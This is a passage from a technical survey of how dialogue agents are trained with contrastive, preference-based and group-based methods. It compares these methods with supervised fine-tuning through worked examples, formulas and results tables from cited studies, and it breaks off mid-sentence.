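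One test compared STAGPO with GRPO using "weak" simulated users. Each sentence in a user's replies had a 0.4 probability of being replaced with a note that it was inaudible. On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, a 2-billion-parameter agent completed 76.8 percent of tasks after training with STAGPO and 72.0 percent after GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter agent completed 81.5 percent after STAGPO and 74.8 percent after GRPO.

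STAGPO began with supervised training on 33 of the model's own dialogues, while those GRPO agents did not. From the same starting point, GRPO brought the smaller agent to only 62.5 percent, and to 60.1 percent when it also wrote the notes. The improvement therefore seems to come from comparing matching turns, since writing the notes did not help by itself. The 4.8-point lead over the stronger GRPO agent is less certain, because three runs of one GRPO configuration elsewhere in the study differed by as much as 6.1 points. However, all three STAGPO runs beat every baseline. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the larger agent led by 3.5 points. STAGPO also requires a developer to design the key by hand for each kind of task.

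If software can restore an earlier state exactly, a developer can compare continuations from a branching point instead. RTPO does this at every turn, working backward from the last. On eight sets of mathematics and search questions, an 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 61.7 after RTPO and 53.7 after GRPO. RTPO also corrected a mismatch between the text the agent saw when acting and the text used in training. When every method received the full history, training with RTPO's scoring gave an average of 79.1 on four mathematics sets, against 78.2 for the best of three other methods that use turns or branches, so better credit assignment may explain only part of the gain. The agents used tools but did not talk to users, and continuing from every turn needs many extra rollouts.

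### Mixing turn and dialogue scores

In emotional support, even the stage of the task is hard to define. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to track a simulated user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions, which represent the needs to be understood, comforted and encouraged to act. The reward for a turn is how much closer it moves the point to the origin, where all needs are met.

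MICA computes two advantages from these rewards and averages them. The first adds up the rewards from a turn to the end of the dialogue, giving later ones less weight, and compares the sum with those of other dialogues at the same turn number, so a reply gets credit for benefits that appear later. The second compares the turn's immediate reward with those of all turns in the group.

The training was built on the simulator and scoring system of the EMPA benchmark. On that benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.7 before training, 28.2 after GRPO and 58.2 after MICA. GRPO received the same turn rewards but added them into one score per dialogue. A third method, which kept the turn rewards separate and compared them across the whole batch, reached 50.3. For this model, most of the gain came from scoring turns separately, and the mixture added about eight points. A 32-billion-parameter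 model scored 73.6 after GRPO and 84.2 after MICA.

Changing the judge used in training had little effect on the results. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional understanding, the smaller model beat GRPO by only 1.2 points, so the large gain may be partly specific to how EMPA scores. *EIBench* (2026) takes a similar approach, rewarding each turn for improving a simulated user's emotional state. *MIMESIS* turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into written coaching notes on individual replies, and the agent learns from these notes alongside GRPO.

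### Multi-turn Preference Optimization

All these methods need a reward for each dialogue, but sometimes a judge can only tell which of two conversations was better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) developed a theory for this case before the turn-level remedies appeared. Its judge compares whole conversations because the value of a reply depends on what follows it.

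Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) does not assume that preferences come from an underlying reward, so it can handle preferences that form a cycle. Suppose judges prefer lecturing to asking questions, asking questions to demonstrating, and demonstrating to lecturing. If these preferences are equally strong, no other teacher is preferred on average to one who uses each style a third of the time. Such a policy is called a *Nash equilibrium*, and MTPO searches for one by having the policy compete with itself.

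To judge an action a in a history h, MTPO uses a value Q(h, a). This is the expected chance that the finished conversation beats another one that the current policy holds from the very beginning, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The update is

new π(a | h) ∝ π₀(a | h)^(αη) × π(a | h)^(1 − αη) × exp(η Q(h, a))

where α sets the strength of the penalty and η the size of the step. Because Q is an average over the user's possible replies, the theory covers unpredictable users, and it gives each turn its own credit. Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium, with a KL divergence that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t after t updates. The proof assumes exact values of Q. With a language model, a critic has to estimate them, which is the extra network that GRPO avoids.

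They trained small teacher models to explain topics to a simulated student, and Google's Gemini Ultra compared the lessons. At 770 million parameters, a variant of MTPO won 71 percent of comparisons against reinforcement learning on a Bradley-Terry reward for whole conversations, and 72 percent against a version that learned from comparisons of single turns. At 3 billion parameters, it won 86 percent against reinforcement learning on the whole-conversation reward.

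In a second task, a car dealer tried to sell at a high price, so the true reward was known. Reinforcement learning on the price itself earned an average of 58.4. MTPO, which was trained only on which of two conversations had done better, earned 57.1, so comparing whole conversations lost little information in this case. No people took part in either experiment.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

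A company's records may contain thousands of conversations that customers marked as good or bad, but each took place only once, so there is no group or natural pair to compare. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) in 2024 to learn from such single labels. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

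Let r = log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) be the change in a reply's log-probability since the start of training. The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference model, which training treats as a constant. The loss for one example is

good example: λ₊ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

bad example: λ₋ × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

The loss falls when a good reply gains more than z or a bad reply gains less than z. Developers can use the weights λ₊ and λ₋ to compensate for having many more labels of one kind than the other.

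At the start, r and z are both zero, so with equal weights every example has the same influence on the update. Over the hundred liabilities conversations, training therefore makes the clarifying question more probable and the vague answer less probable, while the updates for the guess cancel out, much as in reinforcement learning. DPO on random pairs of these successes and failures would, on average, start by changing the model in the same direction. Later in training, if a reply labelled good has become much less probable, DPO gives its pair a weight close to the maximum, while KTO gives the example almost none. A wrong label therefore does less harm under KTO, but the model also learns less from a correct label on a difficult case.

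Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or exceeded methods based on pairs for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, but they did not test it on long dialogues with tools. Unlike GRPO, KTO does not compare each attempt with the average for its task. GRPO gives a success an advantage of +0.38 when seven of eight attempts succeed and +2.65 when only one does. KTO initially gives both successes the same weight, so a developer who trains on customers' labels can't tell from the loss whether a success reflects a skilful agent or an easy request.

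## What the contrast adds to supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning can already make use of outcomes, through success-only training or supervised correction. The case for adding a contrast between successes and failures rests on four claims:

1. Failed dialogues hold information that the successful ones lack.
2. Setting a failure beside a success brings this information out.
3. A loss can turn the comparison into a better policy.
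4. The improvement survives over the many turns of a dialogue.

### What the failures reveal

In the liabilities example, the agent opened with a guess in 60 conversations, of which 30 succeeded, and with the clarifying question in 20, of which 18 succeeded. Asking was therefore far more likely to succeed. But because guesses opened 30 of the 50 successful conversations, anyone who saw only the successes would conclude that the agent should guess.

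Success-only training doesn't use this fact and leaves the probability of guessing at 0.60, so guessing is still the most likely reply. An agent that always gives its most likely reply therefore guesses every time, before and after training, and its success rate stays at 0.50.

The failures supply the missing count. Let Q be the chance of success after a reply, V the overall success rate and π₀ the reply's old probability. Then

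share among successes = π₀ × Q / V

share among failures = π₀ × (1 − Q) / (1 − V)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels π₀, so the ratio doesn't depend on how common the reply was. When V is 0.5, the ratio equals the reply's odds of success, so in success-failure pairs where one conversation asks and the other guesses, the one that asks is the successful one nine times as often as the one that guesses.

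A developer can sometimes get this information without the failures. If the model itself held the conversations, the developer can compute π₀ directly. Asking made up 0.20 of all openings and 0.36 of the successful ones, an increase by a factor of 1.8, while guessing made up 0.60 of both. Comparing the successes with the old probabilities gives the right ranking, but SFT never makes this comparison. If people or other models held the conversations, the developer may have no record of how often they tried each reply except the failures.

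Repeating success-only training also narrows the gap. After a second round on fresh conversations, the liabilities agent asks with probability 0.52 and guesses with probability 0.48. Brun and Sun's proof implies that further rounds lead to the optimal policy, so in this example the contrast saves rounds of data collection but doesn't produce a better final policy.

Supervised correction can gain as much from the failures if someone knows the right reply. Suppose an expert rewrites the 50 failures so that each opens with the clarifying question. (Two already do and need repair only at a later turn.) The rewritten conversations and the 50 successes together contain 68 questions, 30 guesses and 2 vague answers. An agent that matches these proportions succeeds 76 percent of the time. If it were trained only on the rewritten conversations, it would succeed 90 percent of the time, because the lucky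 guesses would no longer be in the training set.

However, a correction made with hindsight can teach the agent the wrong behavior. An expert who knows that this user meant 2018 might replace "909 dollars" with "1,305 dollars". The figure is right, but the correction trains the agent to state an answer it had no way to determine. Contrastive pairs need no expert, but pairs of the agent's own conversations can't teach it to ask for the year if it never does so in any of them. An expert can add that question when correcting a conversation.

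### When a combined loss beats success-only training

Sarangi and Sinha worked out when comparing successful and unsuccessful conversations leads to a better policy. They add a hinge loss with margin δ over success-failure pairs to the success-only (SFT) loss, which has weight λ. For a single decision, they prove that the combined loss does at least as well as success-only training once δ and λ are both large enough. It does strictly better unless all the replies that can succeed are equally likely to succeed.

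The table applies their formula to the liabilities question, using the version of the hinge that measures changes relative to the reference model. Each row gives the policy that exactly minimises the loss.

| Training | Ask | Guess | Vague answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Successes only | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Margin 0, SFT weight 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
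| Margin 5, SFT weight 10 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Margin 5, SFT weight 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | under 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Margin 5, no SFT | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.89 |

With a margin of 0, the contrast does harm. Success-only training raises the probability of asking relative to guessing by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the margin is below the logarithm of this factor, here 0.59, only the pairs with a lucky guess still affect the hinge loss, and they lower the ratio again. Sarangi and Sinha prove, for two replies, that the combined loss always does worse than success-only training at such margins.

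With a margin of 5, the contrast helps. At an SFT weight of 10, it only moves probability from the vague answer to asking a question. At a weight of 1, asking becomes the most likely reply, so the agent would ask even if it didn't sample its replies.

The calculation in the last row, which suggests dropping the SFT term, assumes that training can set the probability of every reply separately. In a neural network the same weights produce every reply, so lowering the probability of one can change the probabilities of others. Sarangi and Sinha list this among the limits of their theory. In their experiment, contrary to the calculation, the contrastive losses overtook SFT as the weight of the SFT term grew.

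That experiment was about search, not dialogue. A language model received a query and produced short identifiers for passages in a collection of 8.84 million. A second model scored the passages for relevance. The researchers started from early and late checkpoints of the search model. The table shows the expected score when the model samples its results, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
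|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| SFT on successes | 0.647 | 0.695 |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.651 |
| DPO plus SFT | 0.527 | 0.657 |
| Hinge with reference, plus SFT | 0.684 | 0.723 |

The hinge result uses the best of 45 combinations of margin and weight, which the researchers selected on validation data. DPO, with or without an SFT term, did worse than SFT from both checkpoints. Adding a contrast therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, even for single decisions.

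The results changed when the model returned its most probable outputs instead of sampling. SFT lowered the final checkpoint's average score from 0.474 to 0.454, while the combined hinge loss raised it to 0.515. Training only on successes can make good outputs more probable without making them the most probable, as with the clarifying question.

The theory also predicts that contrast adds nothing when every reply either always succeeds or always fails, because success-only training already puts all the probability on replies that succeed. Complete solutions to mathematics problems fit this case, since a checker always gives the same solution the same verdict. Yet some of the earlier evidence for negative examples comes from mathematics. Setlur, Garg and colleagues reported in 2024 that learning from failed solutions made synthetic training data eight times as efficient. In the same year, Tajwar,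 Singh and colleagues argued that preference training should use a model's own imperfect replies. Sarangi and Sinha credit Setlur, Garg and colleagues with showing that negative examples for single steps improve credit assignment, and Tajwar, Singh and colleagues with showing that negative examples help to redistribute probability.

The two findings are compatible because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. A real model trained on a few thousand correct solutions still makes mistakes on new problems, and examples of mistakes may help it make fewer. The theorem's exception rarely applies in conversation anyway, since the same reply can succeed with one user and fail with another.

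### Why the guarantee stops at one decision

The value of a reply in a dialogue depends on what the agent does afterwards, which training also changes. Suppose a different liabilities agent guesses half the time and asks half the time. Guessing succeeds 50 percent of the time. Asking succeeds only when the agent then reads the right column, which it does 40 percent of the time. Asking therefore looks like the worse opening, although it fails only because the agent reads the wrong column afterwards.

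Success-only training teaches the agent to always read the right column after asking the question, because it did so in every success that began with the question. It also lowers the probability of asking slightly, to 0.44. The new success rate is 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.72, up from 0.45. With a large margin and an SFT weight of 1, the combined loss corrects the reading just as well, but it lowers the probability of asking to 0.34, so the success rate reaches only 0.67. The contrast lowers this probability more because it penalizes asking for the old agent's mistakes in reading the column afterwards.

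Sarangi and Sinha construct a multi-step task in which training only on successes outperforms contrastive training for every margin and every finite SFT weight. The example proves that their guarantee cannot extend to all dialogues, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. They also prove that when the hinge includes the reference model, the exact solution never has a lower success rate than the old policy. This guarantee is weaker, but it holds over many steps.

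New conversations would solve the problem in the example. Once the agent reads the table correctly, asking always succeeds, so the next round of pairs favours asking. An expert who corrected the reading but kept the question would avoid the problem from the start.

### Playpen

Only experiments on dialogue can show how often the contrast helps over many turns. Some results in earlier sections favour it. For example, further SFT on SDPO's winning dialogues brought almost no gain, and ACT clearly beat SFT when there were few training conversations. But the largest comparison of supervised, pairwise and group-based training on dialogues is evidence against it.

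In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained language models on games that two players win by talking. In Taboo, for instance, one player describes a word without using forbidden words, and the other has to guess it. A program checks that the players follow the rules and scores the result, so no model has to judge the conversation. The models were trained on seven games, then tested on new rounds of those games (in-domain) and on eight other games (out-of-domain). The score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of games that the model played by the rules, multiplied by the quality of its play in those games.

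For SFT, the researchers collected about 7,000 successful games that many different models had played. They trained for only 700 steps, since longer training generalised less well. They then continued from the resulting model with DPO, using one of two sets of pairs:

- **Dialogue pairs.** For every successful game, the researchers found an unsuccessful one with the same opening and the same hidden words or objects. The loser could be a game that a player lost or one that ended early. This gave 10,123 pairs.
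- **Turn pairs.** For each turn of a successful game, they found a different turn that followed exactly the same history. This gave 87,626 pairs.

They also trained the smaller model with GRPO, using groups of eight attempts, both from the start and after SFT.

| Model and training | In-domain score | Out-of-domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 |
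| SFT, then DPO on dialogue pairs | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on turn pairs | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| SFT | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then DPO on dialogue pairs | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on turn pairs | 38.7 | 50.7 |

DPO made the supervised model worse in all eight comparisons. DPO on dialogue pairs lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's in-domain score by almost 17 points, leaving it slightly below the untrained model's score. After this training, the larger model played better in the games it completed (70.4, up from 65.7), but it completed only 52 percent of its games, down from 82 percent. This drop is odd because the losing dialogues included games that ended early, so the pairs should have taught the model to finish. After DPO on turn pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the rules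 as often as before, but the quality of its play fell from 56.9 to 46.3.

Horst and colleagues suspect overfitting and likelihood displacement. The design suggests other possible causes. The dialogues came from many models, so much of the DPO training may have targeted mistakes that Llama would seldom make. The turn pairs treat every turn of a successful game as good, which the researchers acknowledge may be false when a player has to correct an earlier remark. The DPO data also left out one of the seven training games, although the in-domain test included it, so the model may have forgotten part of what it learned about that game during SFT. No run continued SFT for as long as DPO, so it is unclear whether any further training would have hurt.

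GRPO also contrasts good dialogues with bad ones, so Playpen is not evidence against contrast in general. On unfamiliar games, the smaller model scored best after GRPO, at 33.9, while SFT slightly lowered its score. GRPO also left general abilities almost intact. Scores on a test of following written instructions were 76.9 before training, 76.7 after GRPO and 67.3 after SFT. On the familiar games, however, GRPO alone added only 5.5 points, and applying GRPO after SFT removed most of SFT's gain.

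The larger model's results complicate the claim that imitation fails to generalise. For that model, SFT gave the best score on both sets of games and raised the score on the unfamiliar ones by 7 points. The researchers lacked the resources to run GRPO at that size, so it is unknown whether GRPO's advantage would have held.

*Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), which presents a training recipe for small models, reports similar trouble with whole-dialogue DPO on dialogue games. The project paired each success with a random failure or broken-off game that had the same task, role and opening message. Training on these 3,973 pairs "destroyed protocol compliance across multiple games", meaning that the model stopped following the required format. The project abandoned this approach and a later one that paired faulty Wordle turns with corrections from a rule-based program.

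### The curious-agent study

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite result with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*. They trained it on ten kinds of task in which the agent has to find something out, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, murder mysteries and customer service. In a customer service task, for example, the agent must discover that a refrigerator keeps beeping because its door is slightly open. For some tasks a program supplies the responses, and for others a second language model plays the customer or the witness.

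The agent attempted most tasks 20 times, with settings that encouraged varied replies. For each pair, the researchers chose the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns as the winner and picked the loser at random from the attempts that failed or took many more turns. They first trained the model by SFT on 17,181 successful attempts, then on 5,260 pairs using ETO's sum over the agent's turns, plus an SFT term with a weight of 1.

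The whole procedure raised the success rate by 47 percent of its original value, averaged over the ten kinds of task. To see what the pairs contributed, Tajwar and colleagues compared the model after SFT with the final model on four kinds of task, and the final model did better on all four. This suggests that the contrast helped, but the final model had also received more training, including SFT on the quickest successes. The study had no control with the same amount of extra SFT, which would have separated these effects.

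Training also carried over to new tasks. In one test, the agent had to try several buttons that gave random rewards and find the best one. Its success rate rose from 42 to 62 percent after training only on other kinds of task. The agent also showed no noticeable loss of general ability on six standard benchmarks. Because the training combined SFT and the contrast, these results don't show which of them made the difference, but they do show that training that includes whole-dialogue pairs need not damage a model.

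Such pairs helped in the curious-agent study but hurt in Playpen, although both studies matched dialogues from the same start and applied the contrast after SFT. The curious agent learned from its own attempts, while the Playpen pairs came from many models. The curious-agent study also kept an SFT term in the loss and used only one pair per task, because several pairs per task had made the probability of the good dialogues fall further. Its learning rate was very low, a twenty-fifth of the rate in the whole-dialogue runs of *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time on the same tasks, so any of them could explain the difference.

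Tang shows that DPO results can depend heavily on the training settings alone. The 16 configurations for customer-service agents differed only in β, the learning rate and the number of training steps. One improved results in airline, retail and banking. Another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the agent lose much of its earlier ability in airline and retail. A single failed run, or the best of many runs, is therefore weak evidence about whether DPO works.

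Contrast can also improve one aspect of a dialogue while slightly harming another. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) describes agents that must switch between completing a task and casual conversation. Adding DPO after SFT slightly lowered some scores but gave the highest joint accuracy over whole dialogues and the best casual conversation. The agent also switched modes more often on its own initiative, with 1.30 successful switches per dialogue.

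### Tests against corrected replies

Training only on successful conversations is a weaker baseline for contrastive training than supervised correction, because it discards the failures. Supervised correction uses them too, but very few experiments compare it with contrastive training on the same data. A fair test would train one model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on corrected replies and another to prefer each corrected reply to the faulty original. Both models would see the same good replies, so any difference between them would come from the bad ones.

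Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) ran this test on writing tasks in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and a simulated user edited them to suit hidden preferences, such as a question-and-answer format. One kind of user corrected every fault at once, while another corrected only some each time, leaving text that was better than the original but still not right. The score is how much a user who corrects everything had to edit new texts, relative to their length, so lower is better.

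| Task and kind of edit in training | Untrained | SFT on the edits | DPO, edit against original | DPO plus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, full edits | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Summaries, partial edits | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Emails, full edits | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Emails, partial edits | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT depended heavily on the quality of the corrections. With partial edits to summaries, it brought almost no improvement, as the paper's theory predicts, because a model that imitates half-finished corrections learns to write half-finished texts, however many examples it sees. DPO needs only the direction of the edit, from worse to better, so it can still learn from partial edits. Its theoretical guarantee instead requires the pairs to cover the kinds of reply the trained model might give.

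But DPO was unreliable on its own. When trained on full edits to summaries, it produced texts that needed more editing than those of the untrained model. The DPO models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim every method's output to compare them fairly. DPO and SFT together gave by far the best summaries but did no better than DPO alone on emails, and with partial edits they did worse than SFT alone. Because the rankings changed so much between tasks, and the experiments used single texts and simulated users, the results are weak evidence of which method would work best in a tool-using dialogue.

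*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to dialogue by using messages that real users had written to ChatGPT. In about a quarter of the messages, the user tried again and gave feedback, such as a request for more detail. Llama 3.1 8B produced a new reply at each point in these conversations, then rewrote it using the user's next message. A reward model removed rewrites that were no better than the original. Training the model with DPO to prefer the rewrite over the original worked better than SFT on the same rewrites, both in a test on real users' requests and on two standard benchmarks.

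Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to SFT using only good examples. Another reason may be that the same model wrote both the replies and the rewrites. Training a model to imitate text it can already produce may change it little, whereas an expert's correction can contain something new. The result may therefore not apply to supervised training on corrections from a stronger model or a person.

Much of the benefit came from sources other than the user's feedback. A judge model preferred the untrained model's replies to ChatGPT's in 32.5 percent of cases. This rose to 52.0 percent after DPO on rewrites that used the feedback, and to 46.3 percent after training on replies that the model had regenerated without seeing the feedback. Without the quality filters, the gain from feedback nearly disappeared. In a smaller study, ten people preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6 percent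 of comparisons. All these tests scored individual replies and did not measure whether the conversation later succeeded.

For agents with tools, the nearest comparison concerns efficiency. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) edits an agent's path without changing the final answer, then pairs the edited path with the original. When DPO followed SFT on the original paths, most kinds of edit made the agent much more efficient, although one run diverged. When DPO followed SFT on the edited paths, it still reduced the number of tokens and preserved accuracy better. The contrast therefore reduced token use beyond what imitating the edited paths achieved. But because both paths in every pair reached the same answer, the pairs taught the agent to reach answers more efficiently and contained no information about which answers were right.

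Other studies have suitable data but leave out the supervised comparison. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to note their private reactions while they talked with a chatbot. A model then used the negative reactions to rewrite the replies that had caused them. DPO on pairs of original and rewritten replies raised a 4-billion-parameter model's win rate on a test of single requests from 24.6 to 47.9 percent. The main comparison varied the source of the rewrites, and every trained model in it learned by DPO. Training another model by SFT on the same rewrites would have shown how much of the gain required the rejected replies.

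## When the pair differs in the wrong respect

In the liabilities example, the clarifying question beats "909 dollars" because it asks for a missing fact. Its length, question mark and lack of figures are *spurious differences*, which separate good from bad examples in the training data but do not cause success. An agent that learns to ask questions whether or not a fact is missing will do well on the training pairs but badly with users who have already named the year.

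### How an irrelevant feature lowers the loss

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study this problem with a simplified policy. In a *log-linear* policy, the log-probability of a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features, minus a constant that depends only on the context. Core features determine which reply is better, and spurious features do not. With one feature of each kind, the DPO margin for a pair is

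m = β × (u × Δcore + v × Δspurious)

Here Δcore and Δspurious are the winner's features minus the loser's, and u and v are the changes in the two weights since the start of training. The loss depends only on m, so if the winner has more of the spurious feature, raising v lowers the loss just as raising u does.

For the liabilities agent, the core feature is 1 if the reply suits the request and 0 otherwise, and the spurious feature is 1 if the reply is a question and 0 otherwise. When every pair ranks the clarifying question above the guess, both feature differences are 1. The table compares three policies with β set to 1. In the last column, the user has named the year, so a direct answer would be right.

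| Change in weights | Loss on the training pairs | Odds of asking a needless question |
|---|---|---|
| u = 2, v = 0 | 0.127 | Fall to 0.14 times their old value |
| u = 1, v = 1 | 0.127 | Stay the same |
| u = 0, v = 2 | 0.127 | Rise to 7.4 times their old value |

Gradient descent from zero raises u and v equally and ends at the values in the middle row. If the two replies differ more in the spurious feature than in the core one, v grows faster than u. When Δspurious is 2, training reaches the same loss at u = 0.4 and v = 0.8, and the odds of a needless question more than triple.

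Moya and colleagues describe two ways a spurious feature can gain weight. Winners may have more of it on average, as in this example. Or the feature may average zero but correlate with how much better the winner is, in which case its weight can move in either direction. Both depend on where the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove the problem.

### Pairs that separate the explanations

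The most direct remedy is to add clear requests, for which asking a question is the worse reply. If the user asks for total liabilities in 2018, "1,305 dollars" should be preferred to "Which year are you asking about?". The core difference is still 1, but the spurious difference is now −1, so the margin is β × (u − v). With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests, the loss is lowest at v = 0 for any u. Even a small share of clear requests limits v. If one pair in ten has a clear request and β is 1, v levels off near (log 9)/2 = 1.1, while u keeps growing.

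Other explanations of the original pairs need counterexamples of their own.

| Explanation to rule out | Request | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions always win | Names 2018 | "1,305 dollars" | "Which year are you asking about?" |
| Any question will do | Names no year | "Which year are you asking about?" | "Would you like the figure in dollars?" |
| Longer replies win | Names no year | "Which year?" | A paragraph that explains how the agent found 909 dollars |
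| Replies without figures win | Names no year | "Do you mean 2018 or 2019?" | "The company has various liabilities." |

Jung and colleagues' scripted pairs are balanced in this way. The counterexamples must still differ consistently in the choice that matters. When Chen and colleagues randomised the actions in ACT's pairs, the agent was worse at choosing whether to ask or answer than it was after SFT.

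Outcome verdicts alone rarely supply the clear-request pairs. An agent that asks a needless question usually still succeeds, because the user repeats the year. Both dialogues then count as successes and form no pair. The developer has to script the pair or penalize each extra turn. A small penalty may not be enough, since CollabLLM's model asked needless questions despite a length penalty.

### Ties

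Length and wording call for a different kind of pair. A *tie* consists of two equally good replies that differ in a spurious feature, such as "Which year?" and "So that I can find the right figure, could you tell me which year you mean?". A coin flip decides which of them training treats as the winner. Averaged over both outcomes of the flip, the loss for a tie is

−½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], with m = β × v × Δspurious

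This loss is lowest, at 0.693, when m is zero, and rises to 1.127 when m is 2 or −2. A tie has no core difference, so it directly affects only v, which it pulls toward zero. Training on the ordinary pairs then has to raise u to regain the lost margin.

The agent can learn from ties that length is irrelevant, but ties don't suit every feature. A reply to the liabilities question that asks for the year and one that guesses it can't be equally good, because asking matters there. The agent has to learn when to ask from clear requests instead.

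Training on many ties takes computation, and some ties have no effect. The gradient of a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the margin between the two replies, and it is zero if the policy already treats them alike. Moya and colleagues therefore train once on the ordinary pairs, measure m for every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest absolute margins. They then train again from the start on the ordinary pairs plus the chosen ties. Under a simplifying assumption about how the spurious features vary, they prove that this rule gives the largest expected first-order reduction in reliance on those features among all rules that use only the margins. A more exact rule also accounts for the shape of the loss, but it takes a lot of computation and did no better in most of the experiments.

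Two experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels. The better choice depended on price, distance, star rating and a random element. Seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, tended to favour the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. To make a tie, the researchers replaced the winner's irrelevant fields with another hotel's. In the second experiment, the safe reply was always the better one and usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Its ties compared the safe reply with a copy without emojis.

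| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the selection approached the whole pool, since both methods then used nearly the same ties. These results show that selection works when the researchers know the spurious feature and can change it without changing the quality of the reply. This is seldom so easy in real dialogues. For example, a longer clarifying question might be easier to understand, in which case a tie with a shorter one would teach the agent to ignore a difference that matters. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural data.

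### Learning from two weak replies

Neither reply in a pair has to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can learn from a pair even if SFT on the winner would make the model worse or leave it unchanged. The winner only has to differ from the loser in the way the model should improve, and training can then make the model's replies better than the winner.

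In their simplest test, the researchers used a feature that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer, and the researchers then trained it on answers with fewer.

| Training | Average number of sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
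| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the example, while DPO moved it far past, until it turned almost every word into a heading. This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk, because headings are the kind of feature that can differ between paired dialogues by accident. If winning dialogues contain one more question than losing ones, nothing in the DPO loss limits the model to adding one.

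Geng and colleagues also tested the idea on general ability. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers by Qwen 2.5 3B to answers by Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge to check individual pairs. Its average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the model's original preference data, which used answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. In a separate experiment, training a model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model improved its performance slightly, and reversing the preference made it worse, so the gain did not come merely from more training.

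A proof for a much simpler learner shows what the argument assumes. The learner and its two teachers are linear classifiers, and each has a cosine similarity α with the perfect classifier: α₀ for the learner, α₊ for the better teacher and α₋ for the worse. With suitable settings and enough dimensions, training is very likely to improve the learner if

(α₊ − α₋) × (1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap > 0

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the learner's errors. If the learner has a similarity of 0.8 and the teachers have 0.5 and 0.3, the first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so two teachers who are both worse than the learner can still improve it, provided the overlap is below 0.09. Geng and colleagues argue that unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, which keeps the overlap close to zero. But language models share many habits. If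 the learner already writes too much and the better teacher writes more than the worse one, the errors are related.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions to the same 3,500 mathematics problems, in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent in every case, even when both solutions were wrong or the wrong one was marked as the winner. The correctness of the final answer therefore accounts for only part of the gain. Similarly, a dialogue agent may improve after training on successful and unsuccessful conversations without having learned from the success and failure labels. A control run with reversed or shuffled labels would test this, but few of the dialogue experiments include one.

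### Pairs from two fixed models

If the same strong model always writes the winner and the same weak model always writes the loser, every habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the winner. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, express this as a formula. Let p₊ be the share of the strong model's replies that have some feature, and p₋ the share of the weak model's. The best guess of the winner from that feature alone is right with probability

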